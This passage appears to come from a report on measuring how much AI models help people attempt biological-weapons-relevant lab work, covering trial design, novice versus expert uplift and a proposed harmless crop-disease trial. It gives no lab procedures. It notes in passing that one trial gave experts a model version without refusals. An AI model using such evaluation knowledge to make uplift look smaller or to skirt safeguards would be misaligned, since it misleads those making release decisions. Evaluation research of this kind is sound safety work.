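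A ready-made laboratory raises the success rate of both groups, so it overstates how many people could succeed, but it may either overstate or understate the gain from AI. If the model is good at finding suppliers and planning a laboratory, a trial that leaves out those steps misses some of its help. The release decision depends on the gain, and nobody has good evidence on the direction of the error. It is therefore more sensible to widen the range of plausible effects on both sides than to shift the estimate in the direction one already preferred. METR also recommends that forecasters record their predictions before a trial, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result afterwards.

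### From novices to experts

Active Site's result bears mainly on CB-1, because its participants were novices attempting established techniques. It is much weaker evidence about CB-2, where the threat is a well-resourced team with trained scientists. SecureBio expects officials to dismiss even a good trial if its participants do not match the attackers they fear, and that objection would be reasonable if this result were used to assess CB-2.

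There are signs that experts benefit more from the models. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. In Anthropic's written-plan trials for Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable. Experts also gained more than students in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, but the experts had a version that did not refuse requests.

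However, a model can only save time for an expert who already knows how to do a task. In the exercises with Mythos 5.1, biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model's help the same or lower, even though its general abilities had improved. A model may therefore help experts little in their own field but a great deal when they move into a neighbouring one, as the generalist teams did in the crop-disease exercise.

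Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial with experts. METR wants researchers to start piloting designs now, before a decision depends on the result. A harmless version could use the crop-disease task, give half of the generalist teams the model and the other half only the internet, and add specialist teams without the model. Comparing the generalists who have the model with the specialists would address CB-2 directly. If the chance of success were 60% with the model and 30% without it, the trial would need about 40 teams of people with doctorates in each group.
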